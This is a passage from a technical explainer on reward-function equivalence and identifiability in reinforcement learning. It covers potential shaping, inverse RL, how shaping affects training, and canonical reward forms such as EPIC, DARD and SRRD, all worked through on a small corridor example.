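These three changes preserve the ranking, and no others do. The ranking covers every policy, including random ones, so it fixes the relative sizes of the gaps between their returns. In the corridor, the hesitant agent's return of 0.76 is 84% of the way from idling (0) to walking straight to G (0.9). It therefore ties with an agent that tosses a weighted coin at the start, then walks straight to G with probability 84% and idles otherwise. The coin-tossing agent has a place in the ranking because some ordinary policy visits each state and takes each action there as often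 as it does, after discounting. Any other reward with the same ranking must have the same tie, so it must also place the hesitant agent 84% of the way from idling to walking straight to G.

The same argument works for every policy. The returns under one reward are therefore the returns under the other, multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant. Scale the first reward by that number and subtract it from the second. The difference, D, gives every policy the same expected return. If the agent can reach every state, then under D all actions in a state must be worth the same amount, W(s), which means that

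E[D(s, a, S′)] = W(s) − γE[W(S′)]

The right side is the average of a shaping term with potential Φ = −W. The rest of D averages to zero for each action, so it is S′-redistribution.

S′-redistribution no longer guarantees equivalence if the dynamics can be arbitrary. Skalse and Abate prove that if two rewards give the same preference between any two gambles over trajectories from the same starting state, they can differ only by potential shaping and positive scaling.

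| What must stay the same | In one known environment | In every environment with the same γ |
|---|---|---|
| The best policies | Any optimality-preserving transformation | Potential shaping and positive scaling are safe, and no other added term is safe for every reward |
| The ranking of all policies | Potential shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution | Potential shaping and positive scaling |

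Adding a constant to every reward is a form of potential shaping, so it isn't listed separately. With γ = 0.9, a potential of −50 in every state adds 0.9 × (−50) + 50 = 5 to each transition. If the episode ends at G and the potential there is −50 instead of 0, staying at A forever is worth 50, while walking to G is worth only 5 + 0.9 × 6 = 10.4.

### What can data pin down?

Researchers call a reward partially identifiable when, as with demonstrations in the corridor, several candidates fit even unlimited data. Skalse and colleagues worked out which changes to a reward each common kind of data fails to detect:

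| Data, in unlimited supply | Changes that the data cannot detect |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy that uses every best action | Optimality-preserving transformations |
| A Boltzmann-rational policy | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Changes to impossible transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and changes to unreachable transitions |
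| Error-free comparisons of fragments | Positive scaling and changes to impossible transitions, plus more in some environments |

The result for optimal behaviour assumes that any action the expert never takes is worse than the ones it does take, which rules out the all-zero reward. But an expert's trajectories contain no information about states the expert doesn't visit. If the expert starts at B and walks to G, the true reward could give 5 for every step spent at A. Staying there would give a total reward of 50, so there would also have to be a penalty of more than 44 for stepping from B to A, or the expert would have gone there.

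A Boltzmann-rational agent makes mistakes, but makes worse ones less often. It chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × Adv(s, a)), where Adv is the action's advantage relative to the optimal policy and β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. With β = 10, the agent in the corridor goes from A to B about 71% of the time and stays at A about 29% of the time. An observer who knows β can take the logarithm of the ratio between these frequencies, which is 0.9, and divide it by 10 to find that staying loses 0.09 in return. The observer couldn't infer this loss from an optimal agent's behaviour, because an optimal agent never stays at A. An observer who doesn't know β can't recover the scale of the reward, because doubling every reward and halving β leads to the same behaviour.

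Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for maximum-entropy agents, which maximise their return plus a bonus for keeping their choices random.

Comparisons of fragments reveal the most about a reward function. The theorem allows people to compare a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is 0. With β = 1, they would choose the step from B to G over the empty fragment about 73% of the time, and the log odds, ln(0.73/0.27), recover the step's reward of 1. Real studies rarely include this comparison. Christiano and colleagues, for example, had people compare clips of equal length.

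Comparisons of whole trajectories reveal less, because potential shaping changes the return of every trajectory from the same start by the same amount.

Error-free comparisons contain less information than noisy ones, because the error rate shows how far apart two options are. Suppose pressing the button gives a reward of 10 for green or −9 for red, with equal probability, walking away gives 0.2, and nothing follows either choice. Pressing is better because its average reward is 0.5. Someone who never makes mistakes will always rank green first, then walking away, then nothing, then red. A reward of 2 for green would produce the same ranking, but pressing would then average −3.5 and the agent would walk away.

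Skalse and colleagues find that the other kinds of data in the table contain enough information to compute an optimal policy, as long as the environment stays the same. Their results also assume unlimited data and people who behave exactly as the model describes, though they acknowledge that human demonstrations rarely fit the model exactly.

### What happens when the dynamics change

The lamp example understates the problem. Someone who only watches an agent decide whether to press the button can learn, at best, that pressing is worth 0.5 on average. Many pairs of rewards fit this:

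| Reward for green | Reward for red | Average when green is 50% likely | Average when green is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | −9 | 0.5 | 8.1 |
| 124.875 | −123.875 | 0.5 | 100 |
| −125.125 | 126.125 | 0.5 | −100 |

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds for any reward R₁, any two dynamics τ₁ and τ₂, and any target function L(s, a). There is always a reward R₂ that differs from R₁ only by S′-redistribution under τ₁, and whose average under τ₂ is exactly L(s, a) for every state and action where the two dynamics differ. The proof treats the rewards for an action's possible outcomes as unknowns in two linear equations. One equation keeps the average under τ₁ the same as R₁'s, and the other sets the average under τ₂ to L(s, a). Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so the equations always have a solution.

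S′-redistribution changes how reward is spread across possible next states while keeping the expected reward for each action in each state the same. It doesn't change the behaviour of optimal, Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy demonstrators, so a reward learned from their demonstrations in one environment could turn out to be almost anything in another with different transition probabilities. This doesn't apply to noisy comparisons of trajectories, where people see which next state occurred.

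The theorem describes the worst case. A small change in the dynamics can do this much damage only when rewards are extreme. If green becomes 51% likely instead of 50%, raising the average to 100 requires rewards of 4,975.5 for green and −4,974.5 for red. If all rewards are between −10 and 10, the same change can shift the average by at most 0.2. Skalse and Abate prove that without such restrictions, even a tiny change to the dynamics in a single state removes any guarantee that the learned reward has the right best policies.

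They prove a similar result for the discount factor. Suppose a learned version of the corridor's reward includes shaping with Φ(A) = 100 and Φ = 0 elsewhere. With γ = 0.9, staying at A forever returns −100 and walking to G returns −99.1, so walking is better by the usual 0.9. If someone then trains an agent on this same reward with γ = 0.8, staying returns −50 and walking returns −99.2. The agent will stay at A, although walking would still be best under the original reward.

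One way to avoid the problem with the lamps is to allow only rewards that depend on the state and action, not on the outcome. S′-redistribution then has nothing to redistribute. Skalse and Abate warn that this helps only if the true reward has that form, and potential shaping can still cause a similar problem. Suppose pressing the button gives a reward of −4.5 and moving on from the green lamp one step later gives 10. Neither reward depends on the outcome of the action. With γ = 0.9 and a 50% chance of green, pressing is worth −4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 0, so this reward function is equivalent to one that is zero everywhere. If green becomes 90% likely, pressing is worth 3.6 and the equivalence no longer holds.

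### Narrowing the possibilities

Many recent papers assume rewards of this restricted form, R(s, a), and maximum-entropy demonstrators. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives the full set of rewards that fit such a demonstrator. Up to a choice of units, they are

R(s, a) = log π(a | s) + c(s) − γE[c(S′)]

where π is the observed policy and c is any function of the state. The last two terms are potential shaping with Φ = −c, averaged over next states.

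When c = 0, the reward is just the logarithm of the policy. If an agent at A goes to B 70% of the time and stays 30%, the reward is −0.36 for going and −1.20 for staying. This reward explains the behaviour perfectly because it only restates the agent's action probabilities as rewards.

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) arrives at the same set and picks one member of it by least squares. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats tasks with a fixed number of steps, where choosing a value for every state at every time step leaves exactly one reward that fits. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the result to continuous states and actions, such as a robot's joint angles. There, too, the data don't determine potential shaping or the reward for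 anything the agent does with probability zero.

A researcher has to add an assumption to get a single answer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) discusses fixing the reward of a reference action, such as doing nothing. In the corridor, requiring a reward of 0 for staying put turns the column of advantages back into the original reward. This works because the original reward for staying put is 0; otherwise, the same rule would produce a different and misleading table. The paper also proves that any member of the set is good enough for comparing policies while the dynamics and the discount factor stay fixed. The choice matters when either changes, or when someone, such as an auditor, wants to interpret the reward's structure.

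Another assumption is that the reward depends only on the current state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that this determines the reward up to an added constant exactly when only constant potentials have a shaping term whose average is the same for every action in each state. The corridor meets this condition. From A the agent can stay or go to B, so the averages match only if A and B have the same potential, and the moves from B require G to have that potential too. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives a related condition on the dynamics under which a learned state-only reward carries over to new environments.

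Demonstrations from more than one environment can also help identify the reward function. If an observer learns that pressing the button is worth 0.5 on average when green is 50% likely and 8.1 when it is 90% likely, only +10 for green and −9 for red fit both averages. With three lamps, two environments would not be enough to determine all three rewards.

Earlier work guaranteed that rewards learned from two experts with different dynamics would transfer, but it assumed complete knowledge of the experts' policies. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the earlier conditions can fail to guarantee transfer when only demonstrations are available. It proves that two experts are still enough for transfer to any dynamics if their dynamics differ sufficiently, while a single expert supports transfer only to similar dynamics.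 Because expert demonstrations are expensive, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues developed a method that chooses which dynamics to collect them in (*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). In their experiments, it needed significantly fewer demonstrations.

### What this means for an auditor

An auditor who treats more rewards as equivalent can find a simpler one to inspect, but it is guaranteed to share less with the original. If the auditor only needs to preserve the best policy in one environment, every reward reduces to 0 for the right moves and −1 for the wrong ones. If the ranking of policies in that environment must stay the same, the penalty of 5 for turning back has to remain in some form, but the auditor can replace +10 and −9 with 0.5 for either lamp. If the ranking must stay the same under all dynamics, the 19-point gap between the lamps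 has to remain too, which leaves the auditor more to read.

If the designer wanted the agent to treat both lamps alike, the gap is a serious fault, and averaging it away would hide it. If the reward came only from demonstrations with the original button, the gap isn't evidence that the demonstrators preferred green, because they would have behaved the same way without the gap. An auditor who wants to know what the demonstrators valued can therefore ignore it. But an agent trained on that reward with the rewired button will still earn 8.1 per press, so the gap has to stay in if the auditor wants to know what agents will learn from the reward in other environments.

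## Where equivalent rewards still lead to different behaviour

An auditor who reads a simplified reward in place of the original assumes that an agent would behave the same way under both. The theorems support this only for agents that have finished learning. Potential shaping preserves the ranking of policies, but an agent still has to find a good policy, and shaping can make that search easier or harder. Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, is guaranteed to find the best policy only if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Real training is finite, so agents trained on equivalent rewards can end up with different policies.

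When a task is hard to learn, an agent trained on the original reward may end up with a different policy from one trained on the simplified version, which Jenner and Gleave list among the limitations of reward preprocessing. Learned rewards are especially prone to this problem because they often give credit for progress, which can guide an agent early in training, and simplification removes that credit.

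### Shaping as a head start

Q-learning keeps a table with an estimated value Q(s, a) for each action in each state. After each step, it moves one estimate part of the way towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The bracket is the error in the old estimate, and the learning rate α sets how much of it to correct. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two learners of this kind. One receives shaped rewards, while the other receives the original rewards but starts with estimates that are higher by Φ(s) in each state s. If both have the same experiences, they make identical updates.

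In the corridor, with a learning rate of 0.5 and potentials of −2, −1 and 0, a shaped learner that starts with 0 everywhere receives 1.1 for going from A to B, so its estimate for that move rises by 0.55. The unshaped learner starts at −2 for both moves from A and −1 for every move from B. It receives 0 for the same step, but its estimates are higher at B than at A. Its error is therefore 0 + 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1, and its estimate for the move also rises by 0.55.

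The shaped learner's error includes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) because those terms are in its reward. The unshaped learner's error includes the same terms because its estimates for s′ and s are higher by Φ(s′) and Φ(s). The two value tables therefore differ by Φ(s) throughout learning. Because Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, the learners will act alike if they choose actions by comparing values. This covers always taking the action with the highest estimated value (greedy), usually taking it but sometimes picking at random (ε-greedy), and taking higher-valued actions more often (softmax).

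Shaping a reward is therefore like giving the learner different first guesses, and these can matter a great deal. Suppose a greedy learner in the corridor starts with 0 everywhere and breaks ties at random:

| Version of the corridor's reward | Equivalent starting values without shaping | Early behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 everywhere | Wanders at random until it first enters G |
| Shaped with V⋆ (the advantages) | 0.9 at A, 1 at B, 0 at G | Tries each wrong move at most once on its way to G |
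| Shaped with potentials −2, −1, 0 | −2 at A, −1 at B, 0 at G | Stays at A forever if it tries staying first |

With the advantages as rewards, every wrong move has a negative reward, so its estimate drops below those of untried moves. With the potentials −2, −1 and 0, staying at A earns 0.2. If the learner tries this first, the estimate for staying rises above the estimate of 0 for going to B, so the learner never tries going to B, which earns 1.1. A learner that sometimes explores will eventually correct the mistake, but the estimate for staying keeps rising towards 2 in the meantime, so a single exploratory step won't be enough.

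Wiewiora connects this to earlier results on tasks where an agent has to reach a goal. If the starting values are too low, like the −2 at A, where the true value is 0.9, the time needed to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are too high and actions have predictable outcomes, the time grows only polynomially, because the actions the agent tries turn out worse than estimated and it switches to others.

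### Does this apply to neural networks?

Wiewiora proved the result for Q-learning with a table and noted that it extends to Sarsa and other temporal-difference methods, which also update estimates using later estimates. It doesn't cover some other algorithms, such as R-max, which builds a model of the environment and fully solves it whenever it learns about a new state. Grześ (2017) shows in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that shaping doesn't affect how R-max explores if the potential is 0 in terminal states and in states the agent doesn't yet know well. Two rewards that differ only by such shaping lead R-max to the same behaviour even halfway through training, because it works out the consequences of shaping before it acts.

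A table stores each estimate separately, so a starting value stays the same until the agent tries that action. In a neural network, each update also changes the estimates for other states, so their starting values may change before the agent reaches them. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that Wiewiora's equivalence holds for nonlinear networks. An auditor therefore can't generally treat a potential as a set of initial estimates when the agent is a large network, but shaping can still affect what the network learns.

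Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of adding the same constant to the potential of every non-terminal state. This shifts every reward by a fixed amount, except on the step that ends an episode, and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

They chose the constant by looking at the learner's first update. If all estimates start at Q₀, the first update raises an estimate only when

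shaped reward > (1 − γ)Q₀

In the corridor, with Q₀ = 0, any positive reward, including the 0.2 for staying at A, encourages the learner to repeat the move that earned it. Adding 2 to every potential lowers every reward by 0.2. Staying at A then earns 0 and going to B earns 0.9, so the learner no longer gets stuck at A.

Müller and Kudenko first tried this on a grid where the agent earned 1 for reaching the opposite corner. They based the potential on the exact distance to the goal, so it was a perfect guide. With γ = 0.95, the matching shifts for starting values of −1, 0 and 1 are −0.05, 0 and 0.05 per step, respectively. For each starting value, the agents learned the best route within 250,000 steps only with the matching shift. With the wrong shift, their performance didn't improve.

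They then used deep Q-networks, which replace the table with a neural network, and ran ten training runs for each setting. In Mountain Car, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and each step carries a penalty of 1. Agents solved the task reliably only with shifts of 0 and 1, and did best with 1, which cancels the penalty. In Cart Pole, an agent earns 1 for each step it keeps a pole balanced. With shifts of 0 or less, agents learned faster than without shaping, but with positive shifts they scored close to zero.

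All the shifted rewards for a given task are equivalent, so an auditor could simplify them all to the same reward. That reward would not show that some agents learned to balance the pole and others hardly learned anything. These are small tasks, and the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Bahrpeyma also cites a 2023 study by Gupta and colleagues that found settings where potential shaping substantially impairs performance.

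### Training with a different discount factor

Slow learning is, in principle, temporary. Changing the discount factor is worse because it can change which policy is best, as Skalse and Abate's result implies. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) states that shaping and training must use the same discount factor.

The shaped corridor's rewards include shaping terms calculated with γ = 0.9. If an agent is trained on them with γ = 0.99 instead, staying at A is worth 0.2/0.01 = 20, while walking to G from A is worth only 1.1 + 0.99 × 2 = 3.08. An agent that starts at B does best to turn back and stay at A, which is worth −0.8 + 0.99 × 20 = 19. With the original reward and γ = 0.99, walking to G would still be best, with a return of 0.99 from A.

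A smaller change is enough, because staying at A becomes better than walking to G once the training discount factor exceeds about 0.933.

The cause is a small leftover on every step:

0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] − 0.09Φ(s′)

The bracket is valid potential shaping for γ = 0.99. The last term adds a reward of 0.18 each time the agent enters A, including each step it stays there, and 0.09 each time it enters B. When the discount factor is close to 1, these small rewards add up to far more than the single reward for reaching G.

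A simplification tool that uses the wrong discount factor will hide this problem. The table shows what remains after removing the potentials −2, −1 and 0 with each discount factor:

| Move | Reward used in training | Simplified with γ = 0.9 | Simplified with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.18 |
| A to B | 1.1 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Stay at B | 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 |
| B back to A | −0.8 | 0 | 0.18 |
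| B to G | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Stay at G | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An auditor who simplifies the reward with γ = 0.9 sees a sensible reward for reaching G, although the agent trained with γ = 0.99 will learn to stay at A. The last column is less tidy, but it shows the rewards for being at A. An auditor therefore needs to know the discount factor used in training, and has to simplify the reward again if engineers change that factor.

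### Episodes that end early

A non-zero potential at the end of an episode can also change the best policy, as it did when the corridor's episodes ended at G. Grześ gives an example with two goals. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the agent starts next to both, in a state with potential 0, the shaped rewards for entering them are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ. The agent will choose the goal with reward 0 whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

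A time limit can have the same effect, even in a task with only one goal. Suppose the corridor's potentials are 2 at A and 0 elsewhere, and each episode stops after two steps. With γ = 0.9, staying at A earns −0.2 twice, for a discounted return of −0.38. Walking to G returns −2 + 0.9 × 1 = −1.1. Staying looks better because the episode stops before the agent leaves A and incurs the −2 for leaving.

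Grześ therefore also sets the potential to zero when a time limit ends the episode, as is usual at terminal states. The second step at A then earns −2, which brings the return for staying down to −0.2 − 0.9 × 2 = −2. Walking is again better by 0.9. State A can keep its usual potential when the agent visits it earlier in an episode.

This makes the reward harder to display, because staying at A now earns −0.2 on the first step and −2 on the last, and a table with one number per move can't show both. An auditor who removes a potential from a reward therefore needs to know when training episodes ended and whether the learning algorithm treated a time limit as the end of the task.

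The correction can also cause problems during training. Müller and Kudenko repeated their grid experiment with a penalty of 1 per step. To cancel this penalty for a learner whose estimates start at 0, they had to lower the non-terminal potentials by 20. The potential still had to be 0 wherever an episode stopped, so an agent could receive a large bonus for running out of time. Some agents kept returning to a square where an earlier episode had timed out. With the shift that should have worked best, agents either learned the route very quickly or didn't learn it before training ended.

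### When the potential changes during training

A potential that changes during training can still preserve the best policy, but Devlin and Kudenko prove that it can no longer be replaced by an equivalent set of starting values, because values fixed at the start can't account for later changes. For a single agent that goes on to learn the best policy, the effect on its behaviour is temporary. When several agents learn together, shaping doesn't change which combinations of policies are Nash equilibria, but different early exploration can lead the agents to settle on a different combination.

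In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) used the agent's current value estimates, multiplied by a constant η, as the potential. They trained deep Q-networks on 40 Atari games for 10 million steps each. Scores improved by more than 10% in 21 games, and more than doubled in five of these, but fell in six games. The median score rose from 45% to 60% of human level. The results for individual games are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried six non-zero values of η and reported the best one for each game.

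Their theory doesn't explain the improvement. They proved convergence for positive η only below (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.005 for the discount factor they used, but the best overall results came from η ≈ 2, roughly 400 times higher. Deep Q-networks keep one copy of the network that updates constantly and another that lags behind for stability. Computing the potential from the constantly updated copy worked much better, but an auditor couldn't tell from the simplified reward which copy was used.

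Other methods learn the potential from outside judgements. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) used a small vision-language model to label which of two images showed more progress on a robot-arm task, then trained a potential on the labels. Many agents trained without shaping never reached the goal by chance and scored 0 throughout training, while all the agents trained with shaping learned to press a button or open a window almost optimally within 200,000 steps. The labels were right only 59% of the time for the button and 55% for the window.

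Müller and Kudenko updated the potential repeatedly and recalculated the rewards stored from earlier steps. They cite Devlin and Kudenko's theorem to argue that this preserves the best policy. Bahrpeyma doubts that the theorem applies, even if the system recalculates both potentials in each stored reward, because it doesn't cover a learner that moves through a series of problems with different shaped rewards. Each problem has the same best policy as the original, but that doesn't guarantee that the agent will find it.

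### Can the auditor look at the removed potential?

The main objection to simplification is that it may remove the part of the reward that explains what a half-trained agent does. Suppose an agent trained on the shaped corridor reward is still idling at A when training stops. An auditor who sees only "1 for reaching G" cannot tell that the agent earned 0.2 for each step it idled. Jenner and Gleave consider this a significant problem only when trained practitioners use the tool, because predicting how shaping affects training is difficult. Someone who couldn't make that prediction from the original reward loses little when the tool simplifies it.

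A practitioner could ask the tool to display the removed potential beside the simplified reward, since together they contain everything in the original. In the corridor, the auditor would see a reward of 1 for stepping from B to G and the potentials −2, −1 and 0. Shaping adds −(1 − γ)Φ(s) for staying put, so the auditor can calculate that idling at A earns 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. If the agent uses a table that starts at 0, the auditor can also treat the potentials as starting values and see that −2 is far below the true value of 0.9 at A. For small problems like this, displaying the potential largely answers the objection.

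The display would need to show the actual values of the potential, because a heat map scaled from the lowest value to the highest looks the same after someone adds a constant to every state's potential. In Müller and Kudenko's experiments, that constant determined whether agents learned anything.

The reply is weaker for large networks, because the potential may itself be a neural network that takes camera images or dozens of joint positions as input. Displaying it then gives the auditor a second function that is hard to read. Even a readable potential might show only that the reward encourages a robot to move its gripper towards a door handle. It wouldn't show whether the agent got stuck there, because that also depends on the network's starting weights, how the agent explores and how long it trains. The auditor could train agents on both versions of the reward and compare them, but one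 reason for reading the reward was to avoid having to train agents.

An auditor needs only the simplified reward to check whether the original favours the wrong policy, provided that the tool uses the right discount factor and handles the ends of episodes correctly. When a particular agent is idling, the simplified reward can rule out a fault in the objective, but the auditor will need the original reward and the details of the training run to find the cause.

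## Canonical forms: one representative for each class

An auditor who wants to replace a reward function with an equivalent one has infinitely many to choose from. One way to choose is to use a rule that turns every member of an equivalence class into the same reward function, much as 6/8 and 9/12 both become 3/4 in lowest terms. That reward function is the canonical form of the class.

With such a rule, anyone can check whether two rewards are equivalent by applying it to both and comparing the results entry by entry. Researchers designed several of the rules below for this purpose, as a first step in measuring how far apart two rewards are. Someone who also wants to read the result would like a rule to have four properties:

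- It gives the same output for every member of a class.
- Its output belongs to the same class as its input. Otherwise the auditor may be reading a reward that calls for different behaviour.
- People can calculate it from samples, because nobody can list every transition of a robot or a video game.
- It doesn't use the rewards of impossible transitions. A neural network will produce a number for a jump from A to G, but no training data ever constrained that number.

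In *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues include the first two properties in their formal definition, for classes built from potential shaping and S′-redistribution together. They also require that different classes get different outputs and that the rule be linear, so that the canonical form of a sum of two rewards is the sum of their canonical forms. Doubling a reward therefore doubles every entry of its canonical form. Ignoring scale as well requires dividing the form by some measure of its size.

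### Subtracting each state's average reward

The best-known rule is part of EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), the method that Gleave and colleagues developed for comparing rewards. Their canonically shaped reward is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S and S′ are states drawn independently from one chosen distribution, and A is an action drawn from another. The formula is easier to follow if m(s) stands for E[R(s, A, S′)], the average reward for leaving s:

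C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γ × (the average of m over all states)

This is potential shaping with m as the potential, plus a constant, so the output stays in the class. It also removes any earlier shaping. Shaping with a potential Φ subtracts Φ(s) from the reward for every transition out of s, so it lowers m(s) by Φ(s), up to a constant shared by all states. Shaping with m then cancels the shaping with Φ, and the last term removes the constant.

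In the corridor, the start and end of a move determine its reward, so one can average over all nine pairs of states with equal weight. Three of these pairs (A to G, G to A and G to B) are impossible moves, and suppose their rewards are also 0. The average reward for leaving is then 0 at A, 1/3 at B and 0 at G, and the overall average is 1/9. For the step from B to G, the formula gives 1 + 0 − 0.333 − 0.1 = 0.567. The full result is:

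| From | To A | To B | To G |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| B | −0.433 | −0.133 | 0.567 |
| G | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The corridor shaped with potentials −2, −1 and 0 leads to the same table. For example, the step from A to B has a shaped reward of 1.1. The shaped rewards for leaving A are 0.2, 1.1 and 2, averaging 1.1. Those for leaving B are −0.8, 0.1 and 2, averaging 0.433, and those for leaving G are −1.8, −0.9 and 0, averaging −0.9. The overall average is 0.211. The formula gives 1.1 + 0.9 × 0.433 − 1.1 − 0.9 × 0.211 = 0.2, as before.

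So the rule works, but it has turned a reward with one non-zero entry into one with no zeros. The step to G still has the highest number. The 0.2 for moving to B appears only because B is the one state with a positive average, but a reader could easily conclude that the designer also wanted to reward the agent for moving there, even from G.

Gleave and colleagues deliberately include impossible transitions, because a jump that is impossible in training may become possible after deployment, and a form that ignores the dynamics remains valid when they change. The drawback is that an error in the reward for an impossible transition also changes the canonical rewards for possible ones. Suppose a learned reward matches the corridor everywhere except that it gives an arbitrary 9 for the jump from A to G. The average reward for leaving A rises to 3, and the canonical reward for the step from A to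 B falls from 0.2 to −3.7. The canonical reward for the step back from B to A rises from −0.433 to 1.367, the highest of any move the agent can make.

The form is still equivalent to the learned reward, so an agent in the corridor would still walk to G. But an auditor would have trouble seeing that. Gleave and colleagues prove that an error in one transition changes the added shaping by at most

error × (1 + γ × probability of its start) × probability of its action × probability of its end

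With one action for each pair of states, this gives 9 × 1.3 × 1/3 = 3.9, which is how far the entry for A to B moved. They therefore suggest distributions that cover many states and actions, so that no single reward has much influence.

### Staying close to possible transitions

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward for this event is likely to be arbitrarily wrong, because nothing like it occurred in training. Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model of the environment to choose the transitions it averages over:

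C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

S′ is now a state the agent could reach from s in one step, and S″ is one it could reach from s′. If the reward includes shaping with Φ, the first two terms together contribute γ²Φ(S″) − Φ(s). The third contributes Φ(s) − γΦ(S′), and the fourth contributes γΦ(S′) − γ²Φ(S″), so these contributions sum to zero.

The weakness is in the last term, which pairs a successor of s with a successor of s′, even though the agent may be unable to move from one to the other. Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that such transitions are much closer to realistic ones than EPIC's. In a corridor with a thousand rooms, for instance, DARD would use jumps of at most three rooms, while EPIC would use jumps from one end to the other. But in the three-state corridor, DARD's entry for A to B still depends on the impossible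 jump from A to G. If the agent picks at random among its available moves, the entry is 0.15 when that jump has a reward of 0 and −1.2 when it has a reward of 9.

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) considers a related problem, in which the auditor has only a sample of transitions and doesn't know the rewards of the rest. A 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 combinations of start and end squares, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. The usual way of estimating EPIC's averages divides by the number of transitions in the formula, including those missing from the sample, so the estimates are wrong.

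EPIC's results varied more as transitions were removed from an artificial problem with eight states, where every reward was 1 plus shaping with random potentials. With all transitions available, EPIC gave one chosen transition the same value, about 0, under every shaping. The standard deviation of its results was 2.84 with about a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with about 77% missing. DARD was more stable, but it uses only nearby transitions, so it can be sensitive to which of these are in the sample.

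Their own rule, SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), has eight terms:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)]

S₁ contains the successors of s′, and S₂ contains the nonterminal successors of s. S₃ contains all the states where sampled transitions start, and S₄ contains the states that follow them. S₅ and S₆ contain the successors of the states in S₁ and S₂, respectively.

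The formula looks arbitrary, but its derivation is simple. The first four terms copy the pattern of EPIC, except that each average uses the states that really follow. The four groups of states then no longer match, so some shaping remains:

γ²Φ(S₁) − γΦ(S₂) + γΦ(S₃) − γ²Φ(S₄)

Nyanhongo and colleagues cancel each of these potentials by adding another reward term. Each new term introduces a potential at the state where it ends. Two of the terms end in S₅ and the other two in S₆, with opposite signs within each pair, so these potentials also cancel.

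Six of the eight terms follow the natural order of the data. The last two pair states that need not be connected, so their transitions may be missing from the sample, but some should be present because the states in S₁ also belong to S₄ and the states in S₂ also belong to S₃. The extra averaging takes more computation. With 1,000 transitions to convert and 100 state-action pairs to average over, EPIC needs on the order of 100,000 operations, while DARD and SRRD need on the order of 10 million.

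For someone who wants to read the output, both rules have a more basic flaw, which the corridor reveals. The figures below assume that the agent picks among its available moves at random, that S₃ gives equal weight to the three states, and that impossible moves have a reward of 0:

| Move | DARD | SRRD |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at A | 0 | −0.103 |
| A to B | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Stay at B | −0.133 | −0.11 |
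| B back to A | −0.333 | −0.303 |
| B to G | 0.367 | 0.375 |
| Stay at G | 0 | −0.025 |

Neither column is a shaped version of the corridor's reward. Shaping adds −0.1Φ(s) to the reward for staying in state s, so DARD's entries for staying at A and B would require potentials of 0 and 1.33. Those potentials would add 1.2 to the reward for moving from A to B, but DARD adds 0.15. SRRD's entries would require potentials of about 1.03 and 1.1, which would lower the reward for the same move by about 0.035, but SRRD raises it by 0.09.

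Skalse and colleagues explain that this happens with DARD because its last term depends on s and s′ jointly, while a shaping term is always one function of s′ minus another of s. SRRD has separate terms for s and s′, but its terms for s use the states where sampled transitions start, and its terms for s′ use the states where they end. The result would be potential shaping only if these two sets of states had the same distribution.

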